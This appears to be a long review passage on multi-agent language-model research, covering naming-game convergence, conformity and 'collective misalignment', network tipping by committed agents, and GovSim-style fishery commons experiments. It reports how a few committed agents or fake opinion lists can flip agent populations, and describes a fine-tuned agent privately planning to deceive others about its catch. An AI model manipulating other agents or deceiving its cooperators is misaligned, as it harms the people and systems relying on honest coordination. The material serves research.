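A fixed point is a set of shares that no longer changes. For example, if every memory contains only "African" and an agent with such a memory always says "African", the population does not change. A fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance and unstable if the disturbance grows.

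A simplified case with invented numbers shows how a slight asymmetry can decide the outcome. Agents remember only one meeting and always repeat a word that has just matched. After saying A and hearing B, an agent says A again 3 percent of the time. After saying B and hearing A, it switches to A 99 percent of the time. If Q is the share of choices that are A, the equation reduces to dQ/dt = 0.02 × Q(1 − Q), where 0.02 is 0.03 + 0.99 − 1. The right-hand side is positive as long as both words are in use, so A always wins, and its share rises from 50 to 99 percent in about 230 meetings per agent. Only agreement on A is stable. If agents always copied the word they had just heard, the factor would be zero and neither word would gain.

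With longer memories, agreement on either word can be stable, because an agent that remembers five successes may not abandon a word after one failure. The starting point then determines which word the population settles on. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting points from which the population ends up there. If empty memories lie in the basin of the strong word, a large population that starts with them will settle on that word.

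In the preprint's stability calculations, agreement on either word is stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. Large populations of these models therefore always reach the same word from a blank start, but they would keep the other word if it already prevailed. With Llama 3.1, agreement on one of the two words is unstable for most pairs, which fits the earlier finding that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the letter Q without outside pressure. For the pair "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so large Llama 3.1 populations never settle.

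In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the equation with a term for meetings with committed agents. They found that the critical mass rises or falls with population size before it levels off, so the percentages from groups of 24 and 48 may not hold for large populations.

### When agreement is only amplified chance

In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) asks when several agents working on a problem agree merely by luck. This matters because people may take agreement as a sign that the answer is good. Tanaka calls agreement by luck memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene variant can spread through a population without being useful.

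In Tanaka's model, each agent holds a probability for every label. A speaker draws one label according to its probabilities, and the listener moves a fraction α of the way toward certainty about that label. If α is 0.2, a listener evenly split between "dog" and "cat" that hears "cat" moves to 60 percent "cat", which makes it more likely to say "cat" to the next agent. The speaker may also have been evenly split, but the listener cannot tell that from one word. If speakers shared their full probabilities instead, a population of evenly split agents would stay evenly split, so agreement among neutral agents starts with the randomness of the words they draw.

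Given a small bias h toward one label, that label wins with a probability of about 1/(1 + e^(−mNh/α)), where N is the number of agents and m is the number of labels in each message. Bias starts to outweigh chance when N is around α/(mh). With illustrative values of α = 0.2, m = 1 and h = 0.01, an evenly split speaker says the favored label 50.25 percent of the time, and the threshold is 20 agents. The label then wins about 60 percent of runs with 8 agents, 77 percent with 24 and over 99 percent with 100.

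GPT-4o agents showed such a crossover when they chose between "dog" and "cat". With 8 agents the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 it was consistently "cat". Tanaka also ran live groups of 2 to 32 agents on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, using made-up labels and no points. These groups still agreed, and the number of rounds they needed grew roughly in proportion to their size, as the model predicts. Each figure comes from only five runs, however.

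Tanaka found the same main effect of size as Flint and colleagues: chance has more influence in small populations and bias has more in large ones. Their results on speed differ because Tanaka's speed tests used neutral labels, while the word pairs in Flint and colleagues' simulations came with a bias that pushed the population in one direction. With that bias, the typical number of rounds grew only with the logarithm of population size, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 added as much time as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Without a bias, a group has to wait until chance gives one label a large enough lead, and this takes longer in a bigger group.

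A more important difference is that Tanaka's formula treats bias as a fixed lean in how agents speak. Groups can amplify such a lean but not reverse it, so the formula cannot account for the Llama 3.1 groups that moved from "straight" to "gay". It also fits the GPT-4o figures for "African" only loosely. With the bias set to match the 59.9 percent for three agents, the formula gives 79 percent for 10 agents and almost 100 percent for 100, compared with 72 and 98 percent in the simulation. The two games have different rules, so this is not a fair test of Tanaka's theory, but it suggests that the formula is suitable only for rough estimates.

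### Who meets whom

These results all assume that any agent can meet any other. Deployed agents may instead deal with a few regular partners, and some may have many more partners than others. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) tested the first case with 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent had three neighbors and chose among ten letters. Across 432 runs, networks with tight clusters or long paths between agents kept more competing letters than networks in which short paths linked everyone. Longer memories made the short-path networks settle more slowly. The clustered and long-path networks settled sooner with longer memories, but into a lasting split instead of agreement.

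In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused the recorded tables to study much larger networks, of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They compared fully mixed populations with three types of random network. Every agent had four neighbors in the most even type, and most had four or five in the nearly even type. In the most uneven type, about half had four or five, while a few, called hubs, had dozens. The tables come from prompts that describe a game with a single partner, so these agents cannot tell their neighbors apart. An agent that could recognize a stubborn neighbor might behave differently.

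With three of the four models, fully mixed populations agreed fastest and populations with four neighbors per agent agreed slowest, in one case taking 12 times as long. With Llama 3.1, the order was inconsistent. The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. This count excludes the two Llama 3.1 pairs on which large mixed populations fail to agree.

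Both exceptions involved GPT-4o, and one shows how size and network interact. When agents chose between "she" and "he", fully mixed populations of 1,000 settled on "she" in 95 percent of runs, and larger ones always did. When each agent had only four neighbors, they settled on "he" in 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 percent with 10,000 and all runs with 100,000. A larger population made the outcome more certain in both cases, as the earlier work would suggest, but the network determined which word was favored. Predicting which word agents will settle on can therefore require knowing the network as well as the model, the words and the population size.

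The network can also determine whether a population agrees at all. Fully mixed populations of 1,000 or more Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on "young" or "old", but populations in which each agent had four neighbors always did, typically within 80 rounds. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbors before every meeting, the populations again failed to agree. Agreement evidently depends on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly, which the mean-field equation for a mixed population leaves out.

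Passaro and colleagues saw little of the lasting division that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found. Possible reasons are that Passaro's agents chose between two words instead of ten, that random networks contain few tight clusters, and that Passaro's runs could last 100,000 rounds instead of 100.

The researchers also measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn an established word among 10,000 agents. For some models, results from fully mixed populations overstated how well a networked population would resist change. With committed agents in random positions, the median share needed to make Phi-4 populations give up the strong word was 28.8 percent when fully mixed, but 12.8 percent when each agent had four neighbors. For Llama 3.1, the share was higher in the network (30.7 percent) than in the mixed population (23.7 percent).

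The position of the committed agents mattered more, as these medians across all models and word pairs show:

| Position of the committed agents | Network with hubs | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random positions | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected positions | 34.9% | 15.4% |

A rough calculation suggests that the number of committed agents matters less than how often others meet them. In the network with hubs, the typical population gave way when committed agents made up the best-connected 2.5 percent of agents, a random 16 percent, or the least-connected 34.9 percent. In each case, they filled about 16 percent of the places in all meetings, so roughly one in six of an ordinary agent's meetings was with a committed agent. The best-connected group reached that share because agents with more neighbors take part in more meetings, and its members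 had about 55 neighbors each, compared with an average of 8.6. A platform trying to detect this kind of manipulation would therefore do better to track a group's share of all interactions than to count its accounts.

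## Experiments on conformity without rewards

In most of the naming games, the prompt offered points for matching, which gave each agent a reason to copy its partner. Other researchers removed the points and showed an agent what everyone else supported. They then asked what it wanted to support, without mentioning agreement. If agents still join the majority, the tendency comes from the model or from the wording of the prompt.

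### A critical group size

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025, first released in 2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia started groups with half of the agents supporting one letter and half supporting another. Their program picked one agent at random and showed it a list of the letters all the others supported, under random names. The agent had no memory and did not see its own current letter. Its answer became its new letter, and the program picked again. To cancel any slight preference for one letter, the program kept swapping the two letters at random.

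Groups of 50 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached agreement in all 20 runs within about ten updates per agent. Groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. The researchers summarized each model's behavior with one number, β, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β always joins the larger side.

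For most models, β fell as the group grew. The β needed for full agreement is roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, so it rises from about 2 for 50 agents to about 3.5 for 1,000. Each model therefore has a critical group size at which its β drops below the requirement. Above that size, a majority may still form, but a few agents keep departing from it, and the time until all agents happen to agree grows exponentially with group size. The estimated critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested.

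To test whether the weaker models lose count in a long list, the researchers asked the models for the most frequent letter in a sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, even with 501 letters that were almost evenly split, so it could find the majority and still not follow it.

The title's comparison with human scale refers to the 150 to 300 people thought to hold together in an informal group. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* advises caution about this comparison, since people coordinate through relationships, language and shared goals, while these agents only saw a list of choices. There is also little data for the largest sizes, as the researchers timed only one run with 1,000 agents.

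### Majority against bias

Swapping the letters removed individual bias from the experiment. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reintroduced this bias by replacing the letters with opinions that models are likely to favor or disfavor. The researchers wrote one hundred pairs, most political, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and six trivial, such as "pizza" and "pasta". The procedure was otherwise much the same, usually with 50 agents, and the prompt gave no context beyond the list of agents and their opinions.

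The nine models were Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and two commercial models labelled "Gemini" and "ChatGPT" in the paper. "Gemini" was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off, and "ChatGPT" was GPT-5 mini with reasoning at its minimum, so the experiments show little about the strongest models or about models that reason before they answer.

The clearest example is Gemma 3 27B, whose groups always moved to "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between that and "biological sex classification". When 35 to 40 of the 50 agents started on biological sex classification, some runs ended on each position. With 45, nearly every run stayed with biological sex classification. Gemma groups always moved to renewable energy, however many agents started on fossil fuels, and Llama 3.1 groups always moved to gender self-identification.

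To explain the difference, the researchers measured how likely an agent is to choose opinion A at each balance of opinion in the group. The balance, m, is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 for an even split and −1 if everyone supports B. For almost all models and pairs, the probability followed this curve:

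P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, β is again the pull of the majority, and h is the bias toward A (negative if the agent leans toward B). The bias is on the same scale as the balance m, so if h is 0.2, an agent is undecided when m is −0.2, which means 60 percent of the group supports B.

With invented values of β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A with a probability of ½[tanh(0.4) + 1], or 69 percent. If 45 of 50 agents support B, m is −0.8 and the probability falls to 8 percent, because the majority outweighs the agent's unchanged bias toward A.

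### When a group stays stuck

Whether a group can remain on the side it does not favor follows from the same curve. In a large group, an agent that has just answered adds 2P(m) − 1 to the balance on average, which equals tanh(β(m + h)). If each agent answers once per unit of time, the balance changes at the rate

dm/dt = tanh(β(m + h)) − m

The group settles where m = tanh(β(m + h)). If the bias favors A, h is positive and there is always an equilibrium with a majority for A. The group can get stuck on B only if there is another stable equilibrium with a majority for B.

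If β is 1 or less, no such point exists. If β is greater than 1, it exists as long as the bias is small. On a graph, the S-curve then crosses the straight line m at two places on the B side. One crossing is the stable point and the other is a tipping point, from which the group moves away in either direction. A larger h brings the two crossings together. At the limit they merge, and the curve only touches the line, so the two have the same slope:

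β[1 − tanh²(β(m + h))] = 1

Since tanh(β(m + h)) equals m at a resting point, this becomes β(1 − m²) = 1, and therefore m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this value back into the resting condition and solving for h gives the largest bias at which a group can stay stuck:

h_limit = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A stronger pull raises the limit, to 0.54 for β = 4.

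The invented group with h = 0.2 is inside the limit. It can settle with 99 percent of its agents on A or with 94 percent on B, and the tipping point is at 72 percent on B. If 80 percent start on B, that majority grows, but if only 60 percent do, it shrinks until most agents are on A. With h = 0.3, the group ends up on A from any start, even though individual agents behave only slightly differently. In an evenly split group, an agent would choose A 77 percent of the time instead of 69 percent.

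These results are exact only for very large groups. In a group of 50, an unlikely run of answers would eventually push the balance past the tipping point, though this may take far longer than any experiment lasts.

### How many opinions can get stuck

The share of pairs inside the limit was more than 60 percent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini and about 30 percent for ChatGPT. To check this, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95 percent of agents on the disfavored side. Groups mostly stayed on that side if their pair was inside the limit and moved back to the favored side if it was outside.

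The agents had no memory and all saw the whole group, so the measured curve already included nearly everything that could influence a run. This makes the agreement less surprising. The main finding is that such a simple curve describes so many models and opinions.

The percentages depend on the prompt and on which pairs the researchers chose. Five versions of the introduction all produced the S-shape, but they shifted β and h enough to move some pairs across the limit. A figure such as 60 percent is therefore a rough sign that the problem is common for a model, and it would be unwise to rank models with similar percentages.

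De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, because more capable models follow the majority more closely. Their evidence is weak. The larger model in each of three families tended to have a higher β, but the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. In the other two families, the larger model also had a slightly stronger bias, which makes getting stuck less likely.

Group size had a different effect than in the earlier study. For three models and three pairs, β stayed level or rose between 20 and 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. The researchers suggest that a longer list makes the social pressure more prominent. The two studies used different models and opinions, so it isn't clear which change removed the weakening seen in 2024. Either way, the old critical sizes are a poor guide to how large a group of newer agents can be before it stops agreeing.

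### A temporary push with lasting effects

A group with two stable states may stay in the second after the influence that moved it there is removed. De Marzo and colleagues showed this by adding committed agents to a group of 50 and later removing them. Thirty-five agents committed to biological sex classification moved the Gemma group to that position, and it stayed there after they were removed. With the energy pair, the group returned to renewable energy even after 225 committed agents had been added and removed.

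The ordinary agents had no memory of the committed ones. The committed agents' influence remained only in the opinions the ordinary agents now held, which each agent saw in its list and copied. When the researchers raised and lowered the number of committed agents step by step, the same number could go with opposite majorities, depending on which side had been pushing before, an effect physicists call hysteresis.

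The 35 agents were a large minority, 41 percent of the enlarged group. The paper also mentions cases in which fewer than 10 percent are enough. Its formula gives thresholds that low where the majority's pull is weak, or where the committed agents favor the option the group is already biased toward. In the invented group with β = 2 and h = 0.2, it takes about 20 committed agents to move 50 ordinary ones from A to B, but only about two to move them back. This asymmetry, which also appeared in the naming game, suggests that a few committed agents may be enough to restore a group held against its bias.

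Each agent responded to a list of names and opinions, and would presumably have responded the same way to an invented list, so an attacker might not need any agents. De Marzo and colleagues point out that someone could manipulate a single model this way.

### What "collective misalignment" means

In AI safety, a misaligned system is usually one that acts against human values or its developers' intentions. De Marzo and colleagues define collective misalignment more narrowly. They call a group misaligned if it settles on one opinion when it would have reached the other had it started evenly split. By this definition, a group that usually chooses pizza but gets stuck on pasta is misaligned, and so is a group that usually reaches a harmful opinion but gets stuck on a harmless one.

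Flint and colleagues use the same term but compare the group with a single agent, so a group can be misaligned under one definition and not the other. A Llama 3.1 group that moved from "straight" to "gay" was misaligned under Flint's definition but would not be under De Marzo's, because it was following its usual course.

Conclusions drawn from the opinion experiments often go further than the definition allows. De Marzo and colleagues write that a tipped population would systematically deviate from human values, and Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that models may "adopt unsafe values". But the experiments did not test safety. People disagree about most of the opinion pairs, such as voluntary or mandatory voting, and the agents only named a side. Testing whether a majority can also lead agents to take actions they would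 otherwise refuse would require an experiment with harmful actions among the options.

### Agents that give reasons

Agents at work usually exchange more than labels. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) applied nearly the same equation to small groups that discuss a decision over several rounds. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents put together stock portfolios. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for American shares became a biased consensus within a round or two. The effect was weaker at higher temperatures and in groups that mixed different kinds of agents. Conformity in Okawa's groups strengthened a bias the members already shared, which is the opposite of the problem in the groups that got stuck.

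Exchanging reasons can also weaken a majority. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran 9,600 groups, typically of 32 agents, whose members sent one another short messages that included a reason for their position. For two of the four models, the initial majority weakened or changed sides in 11 to 12 percent of groups. On mathematics problems, with all four models, groups switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse, because agents with the right answer had more influence. The curve from the opinion experiments cannot account for this because it treats every supporter of an opinion alike.

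El and colleagues also tested how well the average opinion predicts an agent's next answer. A predictive model that used it scored between 54 and 74 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50. A model that used who was connected to whom, and whether each connection was friendly or hostile, scored between 75 and 86. The gap comes partly from the design, because the researchers assigned the friendships and hostilities themselves, but real agents may also trust some sources more than others.

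With more recent models, the subject under discussion can influence agents more than the majority does. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026), agents rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. On debatable questions such as remote work, groups ended close to the average of their initial ratings. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 ended about 46 points below their initial average, while groups running on Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at theirs. In De Marzo's terms, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have a bias on this claim that is too strong for a majority to override.

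Yang's results also give reason to doubt that a pull measured in one setting applies in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved furthest toward the rating of a single neighbor, and Claude moved least. But in free discussions among six agents, the Claude groups converged while the DeepSeek groups stayed divided. A β measured with lists of labels may therefore poorly predict how agents behave when they argue.

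### Groups that were told to agree and failed

De Marzo told Dolan that goals or rewards should make coordination easier than it was in these experiments, which had neither. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents such a goal in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, and most groups failed to achieve it.

Each agent began with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer it. In every round, all agents proposed a number at the same time, explained their choice, and then voted on whether to stop. According to the prompt, they would win if everyone proposed the same number and the group voted to end the game. A game counted as a success if at least two thirds voted to stop while all agents held the same number, and that number had been some agent's starting number. A game still running after 50 rounds ended without agreement.

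Only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded, although none of the agents was malicious. The success rate was 46.6 percent with four agents and 33.3 percent with 16. Most failures were timeouts. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs, compared with 15.8 percent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-14B groups succeeded in 75.4 percent of runs when the prompt described everyone as cooperative, but in 59.1 percent when it warned that some agents might be malicious.

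Several features of the task probably made agreement harder than in the opinion experiments:

- **Options.** With two opinions, one side nearly always has a majority to join. Sixteen agents with random numbers from 0 to 50 rarely start with more than three on the same one, so they first have to create a majority. More agents also bring more competing numbers.
- **Timing.** De Marzo's agents answered one at a time, and each saw the result of the last change. When everyone moves at once, two agents can adopt each other's numbers and be no closer to agreement, like partners in the naming game who trade letters.
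- **Success.** A group with 94 percent on one side counts as firmly settled in the 2026 opinion experiments. In the number game, one dissenter is enough for failure, and unanimous agents can still run out of time if too few vote to stop.

A similar experiment supports the idea that the procedure matters. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) dropped the vote and told agents to move toward the bulk of the other proposals. Groups of 15 agreed in 60 to 90 percent of runs without adversaries, even though they ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model than either of Berdoz's. When a program removed the six highest and six lowest numbers before the agents saw the list, all ten runs succeeded. This left only a few middle values, which made the task more like a choice between two opinions. Each of these rates comes from only ten runs, and these agents were told to follow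 the bulk, whereas De Marzo's agents conformed without being told to. A cleaner comparison would test one model on both tasks and change the number of options, the timing and the stopping rule one at a time.

Agents that work on problems together sometimes agree too readily and sometimes fail to agree. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses records of such groups and counts 1,913 cases in which agents settled on an answer too early or followed the majority without checking its answer, and 834 in which the group kept switching between answers or split over them.

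## Experiments on sharing a renewable resource

In the naming games and opinion experiments, no agent could gain by harming the group. In a shared fishery one can, because each agent keeps the extra fish it catches, while the smaller stock hurts the whole group. Many users share the stock, and it regrows unless they take too much. Economists call such a stock a common-pool resource. Using it is a social dilemma, in which each user gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

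Deployed agents may face similar problems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organization whose agents share a daily pool of credits for an online service. The comparison with a fishery is loose because the pool refills every day regardless of use, whereas next month's fish depend on how many are left.

### The rules of GovSim

Most of this research builds on GovSim, the fishing simulation by Piatti and colleagues. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose their catches, learn how much each agent took, and talk. The remaining fish then double. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and the run ends before its twelve months are up.

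The prompt explains the rules and is meant not to encourage either cooperation or greed. Two other scenarios, a pasture for sheep and a river that factories pollute, use the same arithmetic.

The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's:

f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

Here h(t) is the stock at the start of month t, x is the total catch, and g gives the stock after regrowth. Because the remaining fish double, the condition becomes 2(h − x) ≥ h, so the threshold is half the current stock. When the lake is full, the agents can catch 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, without reducing the stock.

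At 10 tons each, the lake refills every month. If every agent tries to take 12 tons, it fails in the third month:

| Month | Fish at the start | Threshold | Total catch | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 40 (the agents wanted 60) | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year. The mistake is easy to repair early. In the second month, catching 8 tons each would have kept the lake at 80 tons, and catching 6 tons each would have restored it to 100.

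A single agent can still profit from overfishing if the others help repair the damage. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons one month while the other four take 10 each, and all five take only 6 each the next month so that the lake refills. Over the two months, the overfisher gains 6 tons compared with taking 10 each month, and each of the others loses 4.

### The first results

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models from 2024 or earlier, running each five times in each of the three scenarios. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for twelve months in 53.3 percent of runs, or 8 of 15. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 percent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent, Qwen-110B in 20 percent and GPT-4 in 6.7 percent. Most of the other models used up the resource in the first month, before the agents had communicated with each other.

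To see whether an established group could cope with a selfish member, the researchers let four GPT-4o agents play for three months and then added a newcomer. They instructed it to maximize its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted twelve months fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. This difference of three runs in 15 could be chance, but the agents' total catches also became much less equal. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after talking to the others.

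When the researchers removed the discussion phase for the four best models, the agents overused the resource by 22 percent. When agents could talk, 54 percent of what they said was negotiation, 45 percent was exchange of information, and only 1 percent fell into the category that covers excuses and punishment. This suggests that they used conversation mainly to set a limit and rarely to enforce it.

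Adding one sentence that stated the sustainable limit and what happens if everyone exceeds it made groups last four months longer on average. The researchers call this universalization.

### A replication, with mixed groups and a different story

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with twelve models and three runs per model. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted twelve months every time, while none of the other nine models lasted more than two months. GPT-4o's earlier score of 53.3 percent is consistent with this result because it also included the pasture and the river, which the original researchers had found harder.

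The universalization sentence again made a large difference. Groups running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Llama 3 models failed within two months without it but lasted all twelve months in every run with it. Groups running on two older Llama 2 models still failed in the first month.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in one group. GPT-4o-mini agents overfished in the first month, and in a conversation that the researchers published, one of them admitted to taking 20 tons and agreed to take 10 from then on. Whether such a promise came in time depended on how many of these agents there were:

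| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 3.7 |

The researchers conclude that strong models can restrain weak ones. In the last row, however, GPT-4 Turbo agents, which had a perfect record among themselves, depleted the lake within about four months when the group included one GPT-4o-mini agent. A model's success in a homogeneous population therefore does not guarantee success in a mixed one.

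In their final variation, Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where trash piles up. Agents must spend time removing it, and the house becomes unlivable if they remove too little. The researchers call this version mathematically equivalent to the fishery, but eight of the eleven models kept the house livable for twelve months in every run, while only three had passed the fishery test.

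Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion as the explanation, meaning the human tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain. A simpler possible explanation is that agents ruin the house by doing too little of a chore, and a model trained to be helpful may volunteer for chores without calculating anything. That habit wouldn't protect the lake, which agents ruin by doing too much of something they have been told to profit from. Some groups in the house also talked about taking turns with the trash, an idea that never came up among the fishermen.

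### Poor calculation, selfishness or wording

Agents that catch all the fish in a lake may have failed to work out how many they could take sustainably, may have put themselves first, or may have responded to how the prompt described the situation.

Piatti and colleagues favored the first explanation. They gave each model sets of 150 problems about the game, and models that calculated the threshold more accurately kept the resource going for longer. But larger models are better at most things, so many other skills would probably correlate with survival too. The best predictor of survival was a test in which models chose how much to catch instead of doing a calculation, and on that test no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time.

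The universalization experiments are stronger evidence because they changed only one sentence. In the replication, GPT-4o groups were overcautious without the sentence, catching about 71 tons per agent out of a possible 120. With it, they caught 116. An appeal to conscience is unlikely to make agents catch more fish, so the sentence probably helped because it included the limit.

Some models may be able to work out the limit but not think to look for it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt makes each GovSim agent consider, before acting, whether the agents' roles overlap and whether they compete for the resource. All five agents then chose 10 tons in the first month, without discussing it or being given the number. One example cannot show how reliable the method is.

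Selfishness alone is a poor explanation for the early collapses. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month averaged 20 tons each and gave up the chance of 120, so they acted against their own interests. An agent might still overfish because it expects the others to, and the agents can't reassure one another before the first catch. The GPT-4o-mini agents in the mixed groups reduced their catches after a conversation, which suggests that they were not set on taking as much as possible.

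The trash experiment shows that the description and the payoffs matter too. GPT-4o-mini provides another example. It emptied the lake immediately in every replication run, but groups of equals running on the same model never exhausted the pool of money in Borah's game. That game has the same doubling rule but gives agents much less incentive to take more. At the end of each round, every agent receives a third of what it took plus a quarter of whatever is left in the pool, so taking another $3 adds $1 to its payoff and removes 75 cents, a net gain of only 25 cents. Borah also asked the agents to reason before they answered. Either difference could explain why the model did better, so a model's score in one commons game is not a general measure of its restraint.

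### Newer models in the fishery

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight more recent models in a stricter fishery. Each agent needs 7 tons a month to survive. If it catches less, it has to use its savings, and if those run out, it leaves the game permanently. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, more than the 35 that five agents need.

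Only 21 of the 40 runs reached the twelfth month without any agent starving. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs and GPT-5.4 Nano in four. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Small 4 and two Qwen 3.5 models succeeded in three runs each. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 never succeeded. The Haiku agents overfished every month, and their lake lasted less than three months on average. The Mistral Large agents never exceeded the threshold and their lake always survived, but most of the agents caught too little and starved.

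GPT-5.4 Mini's agents may have earned their perfect score by catching what they needed, without working out how much fishing the lake could sustain. Its groups caught exactly 70 percent of the sustainable maximum and shared it equally, which comes to 7 tons per agent every month, the amount each agent needed. Rehm also tried a lake whose capacity gradually shrank to 65 tons, where agents had to catch extra fish early and save them. GPT-5.4 Mini failed in all five runs, and its total catch was about what agents would take if they kept catching 7 tons each until the fish ran out.

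Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) found in *Social Priors* that groups running on Qwen3-32B also sustained the standard fishery. They took 10 tons each in the first month and lasted the full twelve months in all five runs. The researchers then trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents about the people who use AI. One set described users who mostly wanted to help others, and another described users who mostly wanted to exploit them.

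Replacing one of the five agents with a copy trained on the exploitative version ruined all 15 groups, after 3.7 months on average. The replacement took 23 tons in the first month, while the others took 10. In every run, its private notes from that month contained a plan to mislead the others. In one run, it promised to take no more than 10 tons and then planned to take 12, reasoning that the others would see the small excess as an oversight. When a copy trained on the helpful version joined instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year, so the additional training alone was not enough to ruin a group.

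But groups made up entirely of the helpful copies lasted twelve months in only 6 of 15 runs, fewer than groups without the training did. The training may have damaged the copies in other ways, since some had trouble answering in the required format. The firmest conclusion is therefore that four agents that manage a lake well among themselves cannot protect it from one that persistently cheats, at least when they can only complain.

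In a second condition, Rehm let agents write laws as short computer programs, and the simulation enforced any law that a majority approved. Agents most often proposed limits on catches. When there were enough fish for everyone, the share of groups that survived intact rose from 52.5 to 75 percent. This improvement is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. With Claude Haiku 4.5, groups survived intact in four of five runs, up from none of five, which suggests that its agents could support a sensible limit even though they had not kept to one voluntarily.

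Laws did not save groups from severe scarcity. In Rehm's harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56 tons, which yields 28 tons a month, enough for four agents but not five. Agents often proposed laws that would remove a member, then voted them down. To find out why, Rehm took one such law and varied what the voters saw. When the ballot showed that the law would immediately remove a named agent, 8 percent of votes were in favor. When the removal was delayed to a later round, so that the preview of the law's effects listed nobody, 55 percent were in favor. Two thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not simply overlooked it.

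None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. They show that a newer model does not always do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 failed where GPT-4o had succeeded in the simpler fishery.

### When the resource cannot meet everyone's needs

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, varied scarcity more gradually. Each group had four agents, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. Each agent managed a small electricity producer that had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. After using its own surplus, each agent still lacked 2.75 kilowatt-hours per night, or 11 for the group. It could draw this energy from a shared reserve, reduce its demand, or let the public grid supply the rest. It could also add some of its surplus to the reserve. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

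The reserve does not simply double. If S is the energy it holds and K its capacity, the amount it regains each day is

rS(1 − S/K)

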